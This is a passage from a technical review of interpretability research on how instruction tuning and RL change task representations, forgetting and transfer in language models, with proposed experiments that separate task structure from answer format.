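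Neither study settles whether the task state is the same across formats. A circuit for finding the first object in a list may fail on the eighth because the model locates the two objects differently, even if it represents the task in the same way. Word frequency is a property of the input, not the prompt format, and neither study compares open questions with multiple choice. Their results are most useful for checking claims about how fine-tuning changes circuits, since some differences between the circuits found in base and tuned models may come from the circuit search rather than the training.

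### Base models and their tuned versions

Most of the evidence on formats comes from models studied only after training, so it provides little information about what fine-tuning changed. Opiełka and colleagues did not study how function-vector heads and concept heads develop during training. Apart from GPT-2, Rai and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which they did not compare with the base versions. The Pythia models had only been pretrained.

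In an appendix, Yang and colleagues looked for lexical task heads in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The base models already had such heads, and they were largely the same ones as in the instruction-tuned versions, though the base models had fewer of them for most tasks. Patching the heads' outputs had a comparable effect before and after tuning.

This is evidence that instruction tuning doesn't create these task representations from nothing. The larger number of heads after tuning fits a modest version of the strengthening hypothesis, in which more heads signal a task that the base model already represented. The comparable patching effects seem to count against it, but the test could easily miss a difference in strength because Yang and colleagues scaled up the average outputs before putting them into the failed prompts. A base model whose heads signalled the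 task weakly could therefore do as well as a tuned one. The comparison also doesn't separate held-out tasks from those in the tuning data.

Opiełka and colleagues' results are consistent with two possible effects of fine-tuning. It could strengthen function vectors, and much of the gain might then be limited to the prompt formats used in training. Or it could give the concept heads more influence over the answer, which could also help in formats not used in training. The second effect would be closer to the read-out hypothesis, because the model already contains the information that is stable across formats.

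The behavioural results in the first section fit a partly shared representation. Extra wordings hardly improved FLAN, as expected if different wordings already produced similar task states. But when the prompt gave only a definition, the version of Tk-Instruct tuned on pairs of examples did much worse than the one tuned on definitions. If both kinds of prompt activated the same task state equally well, that gap should have been smaller, unless the model tuned on examples had the right state and only failed to produce an answer in the expected form.

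## Whether transfer between tasks follows the internal parts they share

If fine-tuning generalises through task structure, tuning on one task should help another in proportion to the internal parts they share. For example, tuning on antonyms should help more with synonyms than with sorting numbers if the same attention heads signal relations between words in both the antonym and synonym tasks. Protecting or damaging those heads should then change how much tuning on antonyms helps with synonyms.

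But sharing can also do harm. One step of training on task A changes the loss on task B by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, \mathbf{g}_A \cdot \mathbf{g}_B = -\eta \sum_p \mathbf{g}_A^{\,p} \cdot \mathbf{g}_B^{\,p}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $\mathbf{g}_A$ and $\mathbf{g}_B$ are the gradients of the two losses, and $p$ runs over the parts of the model. A part that only one task uses contributes almost nothing, because the other task's gradient is close to zero there. For a part that both tasks use, suppose the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their product is 3, so training on A helps B. If the second gradient is (−1, −1), the product is −3 and the same training harms B. Overlap limits how strongly one task can affect another, but whether the effect is a gain or a loss depends on whether the two tasks need similar changes.

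The other two hypotheses also allow for shared parts. For example, a head that makes the model answer with a letter could serve every multiple-choice task. Shared parts support the strengthening hypothesis only if they perform the tasks themselves and a change that improves them for one task also improves them for the other.

### Function vectors and forgetting

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied when fine-tuning makes a model worse at tasks it could already do. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on series of five Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, with 1,000 examples of each task. Some series contained only classification tasks, some only tasks with written answers, and some both. After each task, they tested the models on choosing the ending of a passage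 (HellaSwag), common-sense questions, open requests and counting objects.

The losses varied with the prompt and the model. After training on five classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples in the prompt, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples. Training on five tasks with written answers raised the same model's object-counting score from 27.1 to 39.7, but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 40.0 to 29.4. Models sometimes recovered a lost ability as they trained on further tasks.

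To explain these changes, Jiang and colleagues extracted a function vector for each test task before tuning and after every stage, using the same ten heads each time. Scores generally fell as the vector moved away from its original direction and recovered as it moved back. In one series, the cosine similarity between the original and current vectors accounted for 87% of the variation in the HellaSwag score, though each series has only a few stages. Across models and series, the relation also held for common-sense questions and open requests. The similarity of the last layer's hidden states and the distance the weights had moved tracked the scores much less closely.

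Training that disrupts the whole model could produce such a correlation by changing both the vectors and the scores, so the researchers intervened on the tuned models. Adding a task's original vector back at one layer raised the HellaSwag score by an average of 7.3 points in one series. Subtracting the vector of the task the model had just trained on also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. For each result, the researchers tried five layers and reported the best one, which makes the intervention look more effective.

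They interpret the results with a formula for the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid \theta, x)\, P(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the task the model infers. $P(\theta \mid x)$ describes how the prompt produces a task representation, and $P(y \mid \theta, x)$ describes how the model uses that representation and the prompt to produce an output. Since the tuned models could still use the original vectors, Jiang and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly changed which task a prompt evokes and left the computation for each task largely intact.

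### Training that preserves the vectors

They then changed the training itself. *Function-vector-guided training* adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha_1 \sum_{h \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert \mathbf{a}_h^{\text{old}}(x) - \mathbf{a}_h(x) \rVert^2 + \alpha_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\big\|\, P^{\text{old}+v}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first added term penalises changes in the outputs $\mathbf{a}_h$ of the ten function-vector heads $\mathcal{S}$ from their values before the model started the current task. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the model's answers close to those of the earlier version with the function vector $v$ for the current task added. The model can therefore learn the task by behaving as if its own vector for that task were already active.

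The table shows average scores on six general tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Ordinary tuning here means LoRA with a new adapter for each task.

| Model | Tasks in training | Before | After ordinary tuning | After guided tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Classification | 54.4 | 27.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Written answers | 54.4 | 30.9 | 49.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Both | 54.4 | 37.2 | 53.0 |
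| Llama 3 8B | Classification | 60.6 | 54.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Written answers | 60.6 | 39.9 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 60.6 | 47.8 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Classification | 57.5 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Written answers | 57.5 | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 57.5 | 51.0 | 55.0 |

Guided tuning prevented most of the loss in nearly every row. Scores on the trained tasks ranged from 0.5 points lower to 5.8 points higher than with ordinary tuning, so guided tuning did not protect old abilities simply by preventing the model from learning new ones.

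This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers controlled how much the vectors could move and then measured the scores. It still doesn't show that the benefit depends on function vectors in particular. Both added terms hold the model close to its earlier version, and Jiang and colleagues report no run that protected ten other heads in the same way. They did try averaging the tuned model's weights with the original's, which doesn't use function vectors. For Llama 2 7B tuned on classification, averaging recovered 16.6 points, compared with 25.5 for guided tuning. Averaging also reduced the shift in the vectors, so a good part of the benefit may come from keeping the model near its starting point, whatever the method.

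The experiment also gives more evidence about losses than gains, because it protects tasks the model could do before tuning. Supporting the strengthening hypothesis would require cases in which a task improves because its representation changed. For counting objects, where the models often improved, Jiang and colleagues found no clear relation between the similarity of the vectors and the score.

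Holding the vectors steady may prevent some gains. Ordinary tuning on the mixed series raised Mistral's average zero-shot score from 47.6 to 49.8, but after guided tuning it was 47.4. On another benchmark, ordinary tuning raised the average to 51.9 and guided tuning only to 50.4. But guided tuning did better on the classification series, with an average of 50.4 compared with 48.0 for ordinary tuning, so the evidence is weak.

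### Shared connections and harm between dissimilar tasks

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by comparing pairs of tasks. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, they tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on one dataset at a time. Two of the six datasets involve judging sentiment (Yelp and SST-2), two answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and two translating from English to French (KDE4 and Tatoeba).

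To find the connections that matter for each task, they used *edge attribution patching*. The method estimates what would happen if one part $u$ of the model sent another part $v$ the signal from a corrupted input $x'$ instead of the signal from the real input $x$. The score of the connection is

$$S_{u \to v} = \Big| \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \nabla_{\mathbf{a}_v} m(x) \cdot (\mathbf{a}_v(x) - \mathbf{a}_v(x')) \big] \Big|$$

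where $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer, and the bracketed difference is the change that $u$ causes in the input to $v$. For sentiment, the corrupted input masks words such as "tedious". Li and colleagues kept the 400 connections with the highest scores. Actually patching them lowered performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections.

Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, fine-tuning on the first task generally made the model worse at the second. Li and colleagues report that performance fell more when the tasks shared more of their important connections. The correlation was positive in all four models, with a coefficient of 0.5 in GPT-2.

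The individual results in the paper's appendix support less clearly the claim that more overlap brings more harm. If every listed change is a loss, the correlation between overlap and loss is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.06 for GPT-2 and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, tuning on SQuAD lowered the Tatoeba score by 87.8% with an overlap of only 3.5%, and the Yelp score by 2.2% with an overlap of 46.8%. The claim therefore needs confirmation, especially in larger models.

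Pairs of datasets for the same kind of task point to a different conclusion. Li and colleagues tested six such pairs in each of the four models, and the score on the second dataset rose in 23 of the 24 cases. The overlaps were often no higher than for dissimilar tasks, as the SQuAD results for Llama-3.2-1B show:

| Dataset used for tuning | Overlap with SQuAD | Change in SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|
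| CoQA (questions) | 31.8% | +312% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 32.3% | −90% |
| KDE4 (translation) | 31.3% | −13% |
| Tatoeba (translation) | 28.0% | −26% |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 26.8% | −82% |

CoQA and SST-2 share almost the same proportion of important connections with SQuAD, but fine-tuning on CoQA greatly improves the SQuAD score, while fine-tuning on SST-2 reduces it to nearly zero.

Answer format could explain much of this difference. CoQA and SQuAD both require a short answer based on a passage, while sentiment tuning teaches the model to reply with a label. A model that answers "positive" to a question about a passage scores close to zero even if it can still find the answer, much as maths-tuned models failed exam questions by boxing their answers. The scores in this study don't distinguish a model that has lost the ability to find the answer from one that replies in the wrong format.

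Li and colleagues also tuned models on one task while freezing the parts that task shared with a second. In nine combinations of model and tasks, all in the two smaller Llama and Qwen models, the second task's score was 2 to 84% higher than after ordinary tuning. This is causal evidence that changes to the shared parts during ordinary tuning contributed to the harm. However, Li and colleagues report neither a comparison with freezing the same number of random parts nor how well the models learned the first task with the shared parts frozen. Freezing may have protected the second task simply because the models learned less from tuning.

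The layers whose attention patterns and hidden states changed most during tuning often weren't the ones with the most important connections. A large change in a layer that two tasks both use therefore doesn't show that the layer caused the transfer between them.

### A task that training keeps separate

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* gives a cleaner comparison because its tasks have a known common basis. A small transformer learns seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating distances and angles or checking whether two lines between cities cross. It receives only code names for the cities and the answers, never the coordinates. After training on all seven tasks, its hidden states form a recognisable map of the world.

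The experiment then adds 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Fine-tuning introduces them through one task at a time, mixed with old training data and a small set of examples from the other tasks. If all seven tasks use the same map, adding the new cities to it through one task should let the model use them in the others. Learning them through the angle task helped with every other task, but learning them through the distance task helped with none.

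Transfer between two tasks tended to be greater when models trained from scratch on each task alone had more similar representations, as measured by CKA, though the relationship was quite noisy. The distance task had particularly low similarity to the others, and the paper calls such a task *divergent*. It is odd that similarity between single-task models predicted transfer at all, since the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together and appeared to use one map for them.

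Combining two tasks should do at least as well as using the better one alone, so for task $i$ the expected improvement after training on $j$ and $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i(D_j \cup D_k) = \max\big(\mathrm{Imp}_i(D_j),\ \mathrm{Imp}_i(D_k)\big)$$

where $D_j$ is the fine-tuning data for task $j$. The combinations that fell clearly short all included distance. A linear probe trained to read coordinates from the old cities also misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning had included distance. The location in the ocean was not the problem, because a model that had the invented cities from the start of pretraining placed them as accurately as any others.

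So a model can use one representation for several tasks even if training on some of those tasks does not update it. Training on the distance task apparently stored the new cities in directions of the hidden space that the other tasks did not use. However, sharing did help the model learn to tell whether lines cross. It failed when trained on that task alone but succeeded when the training included any one of the others.

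The paper describes these findings as correlational, and they come from small models with one clearly divergent task. They concern new cities in familiar tasks, so a model could pass this test and still fail on a held-out task.

### One mechanism that serves several tasks

Removing a shared part also tests the prediction, since several tasks should then fail together. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found an example in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They gave it sums whose answers are one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Pretraining text probably contains very few such sums, but the model learned the rule from the prompt without fine-tuning, and gave the expected answer 86% of the time when the prompt had 16 examples.

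To trace the computation, they used *path patching*, a form of activation patching in which the replaced state affects the answer only through a chosen later part of the model. They replaced states from the off-by-one prompt with states from a prompt with normal sums, and looked for heads that moved the answer back from 7 to 6. They propose that the model works as follows:

1. At the equals sign of each example, the early layers compute the normal sum, such as 2 for "1+1".
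2. At the answer that follows, "3", *previous-token heads* attend to the equals sign and register that the answer differs from the expected one.
3. At the last equals sign in the prompt, *function-induction heads* attend to the answers in the examples, collect this information and add a signal for "one more".
4. *Consolidation heads* in the last two layers combine the signal with the normal sum for "3+3", and the model answers 7.

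The evidence is strongest for the third step. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with the outputs the same heads produce on normal sums, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the normal sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

Each head contributes only part of the rule. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to a simple copying prompt, "2=2, 3=", to see how it changed the likelihood of each digit. For an input $x$, one head made $x+1$ more likely, another made all digits above $x$ more likely, and others made $x$ or $x-1$ less likely. Together, nine heads produced a shift of one.

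Replacing the outputs of the same six heads also substantially lowered accuracy on four other tasks: adding two to a sum, answering multiple-choice questions with every answer letter shifted by one, applying a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later, and adding in base 8. Some accuracy remained on the multiple-choice questions and the cipher, so other heads probably contribute to those tasks.

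Base-8 addition shows the limits of reusing a simple mechanism. The sum 25+16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8, but 60+16 is 76 in both, so the model has to add two only in some cases. It gave the right answer to 93 of the 100 sums that needed no change from base 10. Of the 100 where only the last digit needed to change, it got 14 right and gave the base-10 answer to 83. Of the 100 where both digits needed to change, it got 16 right. With the six shared heads disabled, it gave the base-10 answer to all 300 sums. The heads could supply the shift, but the model mostly failed to apply it when it was needed.

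This is good evidence that one mechanism can serve tasks with different content and answer types, and that damaging it harms performance on all of them. It doesn't show that fine-tuning on one of them would improve the others. All the tasks involve a shift along a sequence, which is a narrower similarity than the one between, say, translation and summarisation. In Llama 2, the function-induction heads are in later layers than the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified, and no head belongs to both groups, so a study that measured overlap only in function-vector heads would miss the function-induction heads.

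### Recombining learned skills

A held-out task may also be a new combination of skills that the model learned separately. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* with ten sentence transformations. For example, the model might turn "The artist applied the makeup" into the passive, "The makeup was applied by the artist", and then into a question, "Was the makeup applied by the artist?"

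Chen and colleagues used LoRA to tune Llama 3 8B on single transformations and some pairs. For example, the model might learn A after B and B after C, then be tested on A after C. It could not flexibly combine transformations in pairs missing from the training data. When training omitted the intermediate sentence, the model rarely got even familiar pairs exactly right, though its answers usually contained most of the right words. Supplying the intermediate sentence for a new pair helped. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may partly learn a pair as one longer transformation rather than as two steps it can reuse.

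A separate analysis of hidden states found distinct clusters for different transformations. Representing single steps distinctly may therefore not be enough for a model to combine them. But the training data included only about 2,000 examples of each single transformation and 500 of each pair, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that larger training runs would fail.

Some studies found that RL helped models recombine skills. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$, but not the combination $f(g(x))$. RL then taught the models to compute the combination, and what they learned transferred to new settings. But Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models often match their RL-trained versions when they get enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that RL mostly makes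 existing solutions more frequent.

Qu argues that both findings can be right because the effect of RL depends on what the base model can already do. He or she measures this in two ways, neither of which looks inside the model. *Primitive coverage* is how well the model performs each skill in isolation. *Full-solution support* is how often it produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

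$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The two measures lead to different predictions for RL:

| Single skills | Complete solutions | Expected effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Appear within the available attempts | They become more frequent |
| Reliable | Very rare or never seen | The model can learn the combination only if some attempts succeed |
| Weak or missing | Very rare or never seen | The model first needs other training in the missing skills |

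Qu tested the framework on artificial composition tasks with three small language models. Some versions performed each individual skill reliably but did not improve with RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training and so never earned a reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of skills, some attempts succeeded, and RL then produced large gains.

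Suppose, for example, that a model performs $f$ and $g$ correctly 99% of the time each, but tries to combine them in only one answer out of 100,000. If RL samples 32,000 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is about 27%, so there will probably be no correct answer to reward, even though the model has both skills.

These results weaken the prediction that transfer grows with the skills two tasks share, because the model may fail to learn the combination even though every step in it appears in the training tasks. The results don't show that RL generally recombines skills better than supervised tuning, since Chen's and Yuan's experiments used different tasks, models and data. Qu's distinction between eliciting and creating a capability also leaves open what changed inside the model.

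### The same parts with different contents

Jiang's and Li's findings seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that a model forgot a test task more when the test task's function vector was less similar to the training task's. Li and colleagues report more harm when two tasks shared more of their important connections.

However, the two studies measured different things. Jiang and colleagues took every function vector from the same ten heads, so only the heads' outputs differed between tasks. Li and colleagues measured which connections two tasks shared, but didn't check whether the tasks needed the same signals from them. Both findings would make sense if harm is greatest when two tasks use the same parts for different purposes. This would also explain why similar overlaps led to gains between question-answering datasets and losses elsewhere. It remains a conjecture, because neither study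 measured both which parts two tasks share and how similar the signals from those parts are.

Overlap alone therefore can't confirm the strengthening hypothesis. Even if two tasks share parts and need similar signals from them, those signals might encode an answer format. Training on CoQA may help with SQuAD because both involve finding information in a passage, because both require a short answer, or for both reasons. The hypothesis gains support only if the shared signal encodes what to do and strengthening it improves a second task whose answers take a different form.

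## Experiments that could separate task structure from surface format

Researchers have to vary task and answer format independently to separate the effects of a shared skill from those of a shared format. Crossing tasks with formats and permuting the instructions would show whether a gain comes from more than format. Swapping task states between checkpoints and blocking changes during training would then show whether the remaining gain comes from better task states or a better read-out.

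### Crossing tasks with formats

Suppose that ten tasks all take an English adjective and all have a one-word answer, such as its antonym, its synonym, its comparative or its French translation. Each task can appear in five formats: a written instruction, a list of examples, a question in Spanish, a four-option quiz, and a request for the answer in JSON, a notation for structured data. That gives a grid of 50 cells. Researchers fine-tune a model on some of them and test it on three kinds of held-out cell:

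- **New task, old format.** The task is missing from the training data, but other tasks appear there in the same format.
- **Old task, new format.** The model has trained on the task, but never in this format.
- **New task, new format.** Neither appears in the training data.

The tasks need to share their inputs, or the model could identify the task from the input alone. Each training task should also appear in several formats, and each training format should be used for several tasks. If antonyms always appeared as quiz items and no other task did, the model could identify the task from the format.

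The format hypothesis covers both answer format and general habits, and these lead to different predictions:

| Held-out cell | Strengthening | Read-out | Answer format | General habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task, old format | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Old task, new format | Gain, if the formats share a task state | Gain, if later layers can use the state in the new format | Little or no gain | Gain, if the habit still applies |
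| New task, new format | Gain, on the same condition | Gain, on the same condition | Little or no gain | Gain, if the habit still applies |

The usual held-out-task test covers only the first row, where every hypothesis predicts a gain. The last row is the most useful because the model was fine-tuned on neither the task nor the format. One-word answers also give working habits little chance to help, so a large gain there would count against the format hypothesis.

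A failure in the last row would be harder to interpret because format-specific task states could also cause it. The first row can help distinguish such states from a learned answer format if the training tasks vary in how closely they resemble the new one. Learning an answer format should help about equally with every new task in that format, whereas a format-specific task state should help most with tasks similar to the training tasks.

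The scores also have to be comparable. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option quiz and almost nothing on an open question, so researchers should subtract chance and rescale, as in

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A rise from 25% to 40% on the quiz is then a rise from 0 to 0.2, the same as a rise from 0% to 20% on the open question.

### The same logic problems in four formats

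*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a grid of this kind from logic problems. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The five tasks include finding values for the variables that satisfy every condition and finding values that satisfy as many as possible. Each task comes in four equivalent formats: mathematical notation, the compact rows of numbers that solver programs read, a story about friends and the cookies that make them happy, and a version of the story that says when they will be unhappy. The answer is always a string of zeros and ones.

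Zhao and colleagues used RL to train three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on one task in one format. The copy trained to find satisfying values for problems in mathematical notation also improved on problems with more variables than any in its training. It hardly improved on the same problems written as stories or rows of numbers. On the rows of numbers, it tended to write long but faulty reasoning.

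This result belongs in the second row of the table, an old task in a new format. Answer format can't explain it, because the required answer was the same in all four formats. What the model learned was tied to how the question was written. It may have learned a way of reasoning with logical symbols and failed to translate other notations into them. Some untrained models, such as GPT-4.1, sometimes translated the rows of numbers into mathematical notation before solving the problem, and their scores varied less between formats.

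The experiment is a weak test of whether task states can be shared, though. Each copy trained on a single format, so nothing in the training favoured a state that works across formats. The starting model was also poor at these problems even in mathematical notation, so it may have been unable to use the other formats.

A comparison between tasks is more informative. Training the model to satisfy as many conditions as possible also helped it find values that satisfy all of them, but training on finding such values did not help with the first task. Both copies of the model learned the same notation and answer format, one digit per variable, so format learning can't explain why transfer went only one way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harder task includes the reasoning needed for the easier one. That reasoning could be specific to these tasks or a general habit of working through more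 possibilities.

### How many tasks the grid needs

A grid with too few tasks might produce no generalisation, whichever hypothesis is right. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, measured this with rules for rewriting strings, such as "aa → bac", which turns "caaba" into "cbacba". They trained small transformers on a million examples each, all in the same layout, and varied the number of rules in them.

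Models trained on fewer than 300 rules consistently failed on new ones, no matter how many examples of each training rule they had. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules applied new ones well, even with few examples of each training rule. The earlier *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) used similar symbolic tasks and also found that adding instructions helped more than adding examples of each.

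The kind of variety in the training rules also mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules with highly repetitive strings, such as "aaabbbccc". With 500 or fewer of these rules, the models never learned to handle less repetitive strings. Mixing several kinds of restricted rule helped, as long as the strings were not too restricted.

Format learning can't explain the jump between 300 and 1,000 rules, because all the models were trained on a million examples of the same format. But the jump doesn't show that the models formed a separate state for each task. Each prompt states its rule in full, so a single search-and-replace procedure can handle every rule. The models may have switched from memorising rules to following whichever one they were given. They also had no pretraining, so the experiment can't test whether fine-tuning uses existing task states.

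Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Mistral 7B, to apply algebraic rules. For example, given $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, the model had to find the pattern in a longer expression and rewrite the matching part. Training on more rules improved accuracy on unseen rules, with the number of training examples fixed at 50,000.

This suggests repeating the grid experiment with different numbers of tasks while keeping the formats and the total number of examples the same. If fine-tuning teaches only answer format, the gain on new tasks should level off once a few tasks have taught the format. Under the other hypotheses, the gain could keep growing. The threshold of several hundred rules comes from tiny models without pretraining and need not apply to larger ones, since FLAN generalised after training on a few dozen datasets.

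### Permuting the instructions

A matched control can show how much of the gain from fine-tuning depends on the link between instructions and tasks. Researchers train a second model on the same inputs, formats and answers, but shuffle the instructions across tasks. In the intact data, the answer for "hot" is "cold" when the instruction asks for the opposite and "chaud" when it asks for French. In the control data, "cold" follows a request for French as often as a request for the opposite.

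Experiments that mismatch instructions and tasks should pair them at random for each example. If the antonym and translation instructions were always swapped, the model could learn that "Translate into French" means "Give the opposite", and the instruction would still identify the task.

Suppose that $K$ equally common tasks have different answers for the same input. The control model can do no better than give each answer a probability of $1/K$, so its lowest possible average loss per answer is

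$$L_{\min} = \log K$$

With four tasks, this is 1.39, compared with 0 for the intact data. The difference is the information an intact instruction carries about which answer to give. The control model can still learn everything else in the data, including the permitted answers, their usual length and when to stop.

The hypotheses make different predictions about what survives when the researchers test both models on held-out tasks with correct instructions:

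- **Format hypothesis:** most of the gain survives, since the control data teach the same answer formats. Gains from habits such as checking one's work survive too, unless the habit involves consulting the instruction.
- **Strengthening hypothesis:** most of the gain disappears, because a clearer state for the instructed task doesn't lower the loss on the control data.
- **Read-out hypothesis:** most of the gain disappears, because acting on the state for the instructed task doesn't lower the loss either.

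The control model might also learn to ignore instructions, which could push its score below the base model's and make the missing gain look too large. A third model can check for this by training on the same inputs and answers with the instruction left blank, much as Hewitt and colleagues trained on answers alone. If it does much better on held-out tasks than the control model, training on permuted instructions harmed the control model's performance.

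### Existing controls that come close

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general instruction collection, with 25 to 100% of the words in each instruction shuffled, then tested it with ordinary instructions. Training on heavily shuffled instructions often gave strong results, and training on fully shuffled ones sometimes beat training on intact ones. The model evidently didn't need grammatical instructions in training. But a shuffled instruction usually still contains a word like "opposite" or "French", which is often enough to identify the task, so the result doesn't show that the model learned only format.

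*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) applies a similar control at test time instead of during training. It gives the tuned model an instruction for a different task with the same answer format, such as another classification task. It also tests nonsensical instructions and negated ones that tell the model not to do the task. This control would be easy to add to the grid. If the model still gives the originally intended answers after a wrong instruction, it must be inferring the task from the input or the listed options.

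Laubrock's study of authorship judgements shows how closely researchers can match training runs. Besides the runs with correct and random labels, he trained two other versions of OLMo 2. In one, he labelled the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts as "AI". These labels followed a rule but were correct only half the time. In the other, he paired the same texts with a yes-or-no question about their subject, so the model practised judging texts without being taught anything about authorship.

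A random-label control removes the link between the text and the answer, so the model has no valid judgement to learn. With permuted instructions, every answer is still correct for its input under one of the tasks, and the model loses only the information about which task to do.

### Crossing the checkpoints that write and read

If a gain survives new formats and disappears with permuted instructions, it probably depends on task states or their read-out. To find out which, researchers can give one checkpoint a prompt that states the task, then insert its hidden state into another checkpoint that receives a new query but no instruction. The first prompt should contain a different query, as in Hendel and colleagues' procedure, so that the hidden state can't contain the answer to the new one.

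Suppose that the four combinations have these accuracies on a held-out task (all numbers are invented):

| | Base reader | Tuned reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Base writer** | 30% | 62% |
| **Tuned writer** | 38% | 70% |

Let $A_{wr}$ be the accuracy with writer $w$ and reader $r$, where $b$ stands for base and $t$ for tuned. The writer effect is the average gain from using the tuned writer:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{tb} - A_{bb}) + (A_{tt} - A_{bt})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(38 - 30) + (70 - 62)\big] = 8$$

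The reader effect is the average gain from using the tuned reader:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{bt} - A_{bb}) + (A_{tt} - A_{tb})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(62 - 30) + (70 - 38)\big] = 32$$

The interaction is the difference between what the tuned writer adds with the tuned reader and what it adds with the base reader:

$$(A_{tt} - A_{bt}) - (A_{tb} - A_{bb}) = 8 - 8 = 0$$

A writer effect of 8 points means that fine-tuning somewhat improved the task state, as the strengthening hypothesis predicts. A reader effect of 32 points, four-fifths of the total gain of 40, means that the tuned model uses any state much better than the base model does, including the base model's own. The interaction of 0 means that the two effects add up, so the tuned reader's advantage is the same whether the state comes from the tuned writer or the base writer.

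The writer and reader effects always sum to the total gain, which can be misleading when the interaction is large. Suppose the fully tuned combination scored 70% and the other three each scored 30%. Each effect would be 20 points, even though neither change helps without the other, and the interaction would be 40 points. This could happen if fine-tuning built a new task code together with the computation that reads it. Testing only the tuned state in the base model would miss the new code, because that combination would score no higher than the base model alone.

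The tuned reader has also learned the answer format, so a reader effect isn't necessarily evidence for the read-out hypothesis. Researchers can test this by using the model trained on permuted instructions as a third reader. If that model also scored about 62% with the base writer's state, format and general habits would be enough to explain the 32-point difference. If it stayed near 30%, the reader effect would depend on having learned to use task states.

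### Measured interactions in released models

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, made a similar calculation with released models. Zhou joined roughly the lower 60% of one checkpoint's layers to the upper layers of another, and passed on the whole hidden state at every token. The "writer" therefore supplied everything the lower layers had computed, including information about the query. At the first word on which the base and tuned models disagreed, Zhou measured how strongly each hybrid preferred the tuned model's choice, in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities).

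Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned upper layers raised this preference by 0.76 logits when combined with the base model's lower layers, and by 2.44 when combined with the tuned lower layers. The difference, an average interaction of 1.68 logits, was positive in all five pairs. Over two-thirds of the tuned upper layers' effect therefore depended on the tuned lower layers, whereas in the invented example the effects of the two changes simply add up.

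OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, behaved differently. On maths prompts, its upper layers had an effect of 3.43 logits with the base model's lower layers and 3.28 with their own. The upper layers therefore worked just as well on states from a model without the maths training, as one would expect if training had mainly changed how the model uses existing states.

Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. The model had to answer short problems in plain text, in JSON, in XML or with the characters reversed. One version learned from ordinary instructions, and the other from made-up codes such as "::DAX::". Both versions had the same problems and required answers, and both learned to produce the right form almost every time. The interaction was higher with the made-up codes in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.6 logits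 in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already produces a suitable state in the base model, so the new upper layers can use it. With an unfamiliar code, the lower layers first have to learn what it means. If so, whether fine-tuning changes the layers that write the state or the layers that read it depends partly on whether the base model can already interpret the instruction. But the four "tasks" in this experiment are mostly answer formats, so the result doesn't show that states for tasks such as finding antonyms behave the same way.

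### An arithmetic test with a same-input control

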